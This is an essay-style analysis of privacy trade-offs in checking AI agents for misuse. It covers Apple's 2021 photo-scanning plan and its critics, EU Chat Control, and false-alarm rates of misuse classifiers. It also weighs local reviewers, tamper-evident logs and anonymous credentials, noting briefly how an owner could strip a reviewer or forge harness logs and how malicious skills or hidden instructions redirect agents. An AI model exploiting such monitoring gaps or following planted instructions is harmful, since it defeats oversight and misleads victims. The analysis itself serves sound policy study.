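At work, the employer sees the most. Microsoft lets IT departments see what an agent did, which tools it used and which resources it accessed. If an employee has an agent on her work laptop draft a letter to her doctor, it may leave a trace there. Some security vendors want employers to see more. In *Why Local AI Agents Are Creating a New Governance Blind Spot* (Underhill, 2026), Josh McCarthy of Arms Cyber says that network monitoring misses local models, so companies need to watch processes, files and actions on the device itself. He is right about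 the gap, but his company would benefit if employers adopted this kind of monitoring.

### Blocking and reporting

A rule that software enforces on the owner's machine needn't report anything. If a policy puts her login keys off limits, Windows can refuse to open them without reporting the attempt to Microsoft. Similarly, the harness could download the whole list of withdrawn skills and compare it with her skills locally, without revealing to the registry what she has installed. Sending the names of her skills to a server instead would disclose that information to the server.

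To detect misuse such as a fake invoice, a check would have to read the invoice and probably much of the conversation around it. It would then have to block the invoice or tell someone other than the machine's owner, who already knows it is fake.

A check can read content without keeping it. Chan and colleagues separate live monitoring, which judges an action as it happens, from activity logs, which someone can examine later. They compare monitoring without logs to a chat app whose filter deletes a harmful message without keeping a record of the conversation. Some cloud companies already offer business customers language models with live abuse checks and no logging. But "no logging" can be slightly misleading, since Google kept logs for 72 hours in one such arrangement.

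A live filter works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit. It can miss harm that only becomes visible over time, like an agent that gradually favours one supplier or a fraud that victims report a month later. Investigating such harm requires logs, and Chan and colleagues note that the logs may have to outlast the agent.

If someone does keep logs, the loss of privacy also depends on how detailed the records are and how many of them a party may see. Records can be totals, individual entries without names, or entries that identify people. A party might have access to all of them, to those matching an approved search, or only to specific ones it has given a compelling reason to see. In the fake invoice case, the mail provider could notice five hundred similar-sized attachments by counting them, without opening any. An investigator would need to read some of them, but could ask for one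 account's mail from one week. Giving the police a searchable copy of everyone's mail would catch the same fraud with a far greater loss of privacy.

### Apple's plan to match photos

The most carefully designed attempt to check private files for crime came from Apple. In August 2021 it announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse in photos on their way to iCloud, its online storage. This was a form of client-side scanning, which means checking content on the user's own device and reporting or blocking matches. Apple (2021) described the process:

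1. Child-safety organisations turn known abuse images into perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that stay the same if someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Apple keeps only the hashes supplied by at least two organisations under different governments, and ships them to every iPhone in encrypted form.
2. Before uploading a photo, the phone computes its hash and compares it with the encrypted list. The encryption hides the result from the phone itself.
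3. The phone uploads the photo with a "safety voucher", which contains the encrypted result and a low-resolution copy. It replaces some vouchers with dummies so that Apple can't count an account's matches.
4. Apple's servers can open the matching vouchers only after the account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches. They can never open the vouchers for photos that don't match.
5. A second, independent hash checks the matches, and then a person at Apple looks at the low-resolution copies. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child-safety organisation.

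The threshold was meant to deal with false matches. Apple found three false matches when it compared 100 million innocent photos with the list, but it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million when it set the threshold. If false matches are independent and a photo library is expected to contain *m* of them, the chance of reaching the threshold of 30 is roughly e^(−*m*) × *m*^30 / 30!. For a library of a million photos, *m* is 1 and the chance is about 1 in 7 × 10^32. The chance reaches Apple's stated limit of one in a trillion only in a library of more than five million photos.

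Real errors aren't fully independent, because twenty shots of the same scene may all match or all fail to match. Someone can also deliberately make harmless pictures that match. The second hash and the human reviewer were meant to catch both problems.

Child-safety organisations welcomed the plan. The head of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States, called it a game changer. Apple also published favourable assessments by outside academics, including the cryptographer Benny Pinkas. They argued that companies which scan photos on their own servers can look at every picture, whereas Apple would learn nothing about the photos of anyone below the threshold. In 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at Britain's NCSC and its parent agency GCHQ, defended client-side scanning more generally.

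### Bugs in our pockets

Fourteen cryptographers and security researchers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, disagreed. The first version of their paper, *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), called client-side scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". In the journal version, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2024) credit Apple with a serious effort and with publishing its design, but conclude that such a system can't be deployed safely.

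Their main worry is that once the scanner is on every phone, a government could demand that it look for other things, such as pictures of a protest. Adding them would take only an update to the list, which the public can't inspect because possessing the original images is illegal. The scanner would also work against the phone's owner, unlike antivirus software, which scans her files to protect her.

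Apple's design addresses part of this. No single government could secretly add an image to the list, and an outside auditor could confirm that Apple had combined the organisations' lists correctly. The human reviewer would also notice that a protest photo wasn't child abuse. But Apple's final safeguard was a promise to refuse governments' requests, and a country where it sells many phones can change the law to require compliance. Abelson and colleagues cite China's Green Dam software as a precedent. In 2009 China required it on all new PCs as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. A bug also let any website a user visited take over the computer.

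Another objection is that offenders can avoid detection. Abelson and colleagues cite a study in which nearly invisible changes let 99.9% of test images escape a match. Running the scanner on phones also makes it easier to study. People extracted a version of Apple's hash function from an existing iPhone system within about two weeks, and within 48 hours of its publication others had made harmless images that matched unrelated ones.

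Careful offenders would therefore get through, but many aren't careful. Facebook reported more than 20 million suspected cases in the United States in one year, even though it is widely known that large platforms scan uploads. Abelson and colleagues rightly ask for figures on how many of these reports led to investigations and prosecutions.

Attackers might also use the scanner to frame people. The human reviewer would probably reject harmless images made to trigger a match, but would confirm genuine abuse images planted on someone's phone. An attacker might plant them by message, because some apps, including WhatsApp, save received pictures to the phone's photo library by default, and from there they can go to iCloud. The same attack works against scanning on a company's servers, so it is an objection to automatic reporting in general more than to Apple's version.

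### The withdrawal

Apple postponed the launch in September 2021, after protests that included a petition with more than 60,000 signatures, according to the digital-rights group EFF. It dropped the plan in December 2022, the same day it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, which would keep even Apple from reading them.

Apple gave its reasons for halting CSAM scanning only in 2023, after the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, asked it to reverse the decision (Cult of Mac). By then Apple largely agreed with its critics. IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) reports that Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy, feared that scanning would give data thieves new openings, lead to bulk surveillance, and create pressure to search encrypted messages for other kinds of content.

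Since the system never ran, nobody knows how many abusers it would have found or how long Apple could have held off other demands.

### From photos to actions

Apple's scanner only had to decide whether a picture was a copy of one already on a list. No such list exists for most of what an agent does. Each fraudulent invoice, for example, is new, and most are made of ordinary sentences, so police can't circulate a fingerprint of every one. A check would need a model that judges the purpose of an action.

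Such models make far more mistakes. Suppose a million people run agents at home and each agent takes 100 actions a day, for a total of 100 million. At the rate Apple measured, checking those actions would raise three false alarms a day. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, and at that rate there would be about 400,000 false alarms a day. Even if 1,000 of the actions were real misuse and the classifier caught them all, only about 1 alarm in 400 would be for real misuse.

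Anthropic designed the classifier to stop an agent from overstepping, and a mistaken block delays the user by a few seconds. Treating its 0.4% error rate as that of a misuse detector would therefore be unfair. Nobody has published a comparable rate for reporting home users' crimes. If misuse is as rare as in this example, the error rate would have to fall below about 0.001%, some 400 times lower, for most reports to be correct.

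A threshold like Apple's wouldn't help as much either, because mistakes about agents cluster on people who regularly do unusual but legitimate work. A security tester's agent may write exploits every day, and a crime novelist's may ask about poisons for months. Abelson and colleagues describe the same problem with a list of about 5,000 words that Europol, the EU's police agency, uses to search text for mentions of drugs and guns. If phones reported everyone who used enough of those words, they would report journalists, hunters and fiction writers.

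Context could resolve many of these cases, but collecting it would make the check more intrusive, since a reviewer might have to read the novel to clear the novelist.

### Message scanning in the EU

The EU has argued since 2022 about how far companies should search private messages for child abuse material. Its proposed regulation is widely known as Chat Control. A temporary law adopted in July 2026 lets providers search voluntarily until 3 April 2028, but exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026)).

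Negotiators are now trying to agree on permanent rules. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises their positions from a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. At least nine governments want to let providers look for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse. The European Parliament would accept searches only for known images and only of specific users. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament also wants a judge to approve these searches first.

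The first of these disputes reflects the difference between matching and judging. Apple proposed matching known images, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organisation, maintains that the technology is effective and preserves privacy. Detecting grooming requires interpreting conversations, which raises all the problems of judging an agent's actions.

Until late November, the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but that is now less certain. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary searches. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. The negotiators plan to finish on 8 December but still disagree on important points.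 Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the proposal, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

"Voluntary" here means that the company can choose whether to scan. If it chose to, a user could refuse only by switching to another messaging app, and her friends would have to switch too.

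End-to-end encryption protects a message as it travels between two devices, but an agent connected to its owner's chats reads the message after decryption. If the agent's model runs remotely, a friend's message goes to the model's provider, and the friend has probably never agreed to that.

### Recall and age signals

Microsoft's Recall shows that data can be at risk without leaving the device. This Windows feature takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so the user can later search for something she saw. After Microsoft announced it in May 2024, security researchers found that other programs running under the user's account could read the collected text. Microsoft delayed the launch, encrypted the data and released Recall in April 2025, off by default. Signal's developers still blocked it from capturing their Windows app, because the sender of a private message can't know whether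 the recipient has Recall on.

A detailed log of an agent's work would be a similar target. It might be worth more to a thief than the screenshots, because it could contain passwords and account numbers in plain text.

Several American states have passed laws requiring app stores or operating systems to tell apps how old their users are. Utah passed the first in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed. These three laws require the store to verify each user's age group, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and pass the age group on to developers. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, just before it was due to take effect, and the state appealed. California enacted a different version in October 2025, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the operating system to ask for a birth date or age at set-up and tell apps which of four age brackets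 the user is in.

The California approach is more private, because an app receives only an age bracket and nobody has to upload an identity card. It is also easier to cheat, since whoever sets up the computer can enter any birth date. Verification makes lying harder, but adults have to prove their age as well. For agents, an age bracket would be enough to turn on stricter defaults for a child, but it would not stop an adult who wants to commit fraud.

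### Checks that reveal less

An on-device classifier can judge content without sending it anywhere. Alongside its photo-matching plan, Apple announced a feature that warns children before they view or send a sexually explicit image in Messages. A model on the phone recognises such images, and no information about them goes to Apple. The original design could notify the parents of a child under 13, but Apple dropped that before release. A false alarm in the released design leads only to an unnecessary warning.

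A home agent could use a local reviewer in the same way, to catch a double payment or a hidden instruction. It wouldn't catch a dishonest owner, who can remove it. It also can't detect a pattern spread across many machines, such as a thousand agents each sending one fake invoice, because each reviewer checks only a single email that looks ordinary.

The owner could also keep a full log herself and show it to others only when she chooses or a court orders it. That would help her prove to the bank that a malicious skill changed an account number. Chan and colleagues suggest a variant in which a trusted representative decides who may use the data. But an owner who is committing fraud will delete or edit her log. The harness could make such changes detectable by regularly sending an outside party a fingerprint of the log, which reveals nothing about its contents. An investigator could then tell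 that the log had been changed, but couldn't recover the original entries. A fraudster who controls the harness could also record false entries from the start.

Aggregate reporting gives researchers totals without individual records. One old method has each device add its own noise. Suppose a researcher asks a million agents whether they paid any bill twice this month. Each agent secretly flips a coin. On heads it answers truthfully, and on tails it flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Any single "yes" may have come from the second flip, so it proves little about that owner. If the true share of double payments is *p*, the share of "yes" answers should be *p*/2 + 1/4, and the researcher can solve for *p*.

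With a million answers, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.09 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether 2% of agents paid twice, and regulators could use it to compare harnesses. But if one owner in 10,000 commits fraud, the true share is 0.01%, and the typical error is about nine times that. The method would miss the fraud even if every fraudster's agent reported honestly, and it could never identify an individual fraudster.

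Anonymous credentials let someone prove a fact about herself without revealing who she is. An issuer checks her identity once and gives her a cryptographic token, which she can later use to show a website that she is an adult or a real person. In a well-designed scheme, even the issuer can't connect the token to the websites where she uses it. Chan and colleagues consider this kind of proof a possible way to control agents' access to services without collecting everyone's identity. It could stop one person from opening a thousand accounts, if the issuer gives each person only one credential and each site can recognise when someone uses it twice.

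A credential contains no information about what its holder's agent will do, and people can lend, sell or steal one. Stronger anonymity also makes it harder to find the person after a crime, so a bank that must be able to trace its customers can't rely on anonymous credentials alone.

These methods preserve privacy well when the owner wants the check or when someone only needs a total. Finding one dishonest owner among many honest ones still requires either a victim's report or someone to look at individual people's data.

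### What would narrow the disagreement

Supporters of scanning believe that cryptography, narrow lists and human review can limit it to serious crimes. Critics answer that these limits depend on whoever controls the next update. Better evidence could narrow this disagreement.

One study could measure a misuse classifier's error rates at realistic scale. A harness maker could run the classifier on volunteers' ordinary work without reporting anyone, then publish how many people it would have wrongly reported each month. The number of people affected matters more than the percentage of actions wrongly flagged, because even a tiny error rate per action can affect most users over a year. The study should include security testers, doctors, journalists and people who write in smaller languages, since Abelson and colleagues expect errors to fall more heavily on minorities. It would also need planted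 cases of misuse to measure what the classifier misses.

The other would be a public record of how existing scanning systems have changed. Companies and child-safety organisations could publish when they added a new category of material, who asked for it and how many requests they refused. They could also publish how many reports led to an investigation and how many were wrong. The fear of expansion would look weaker if the lists had stayed narrow for years under governments that wanted more, and stronger if categories had been added repeatedly.

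Even if a scanner has a clean record, a future government could demand more from it. How much weight to give that risk depends partly on how one judges one's own government. Someone who trusts hers may accept a check that would be dangerous for a dissident elsewhere with the same model of phone.
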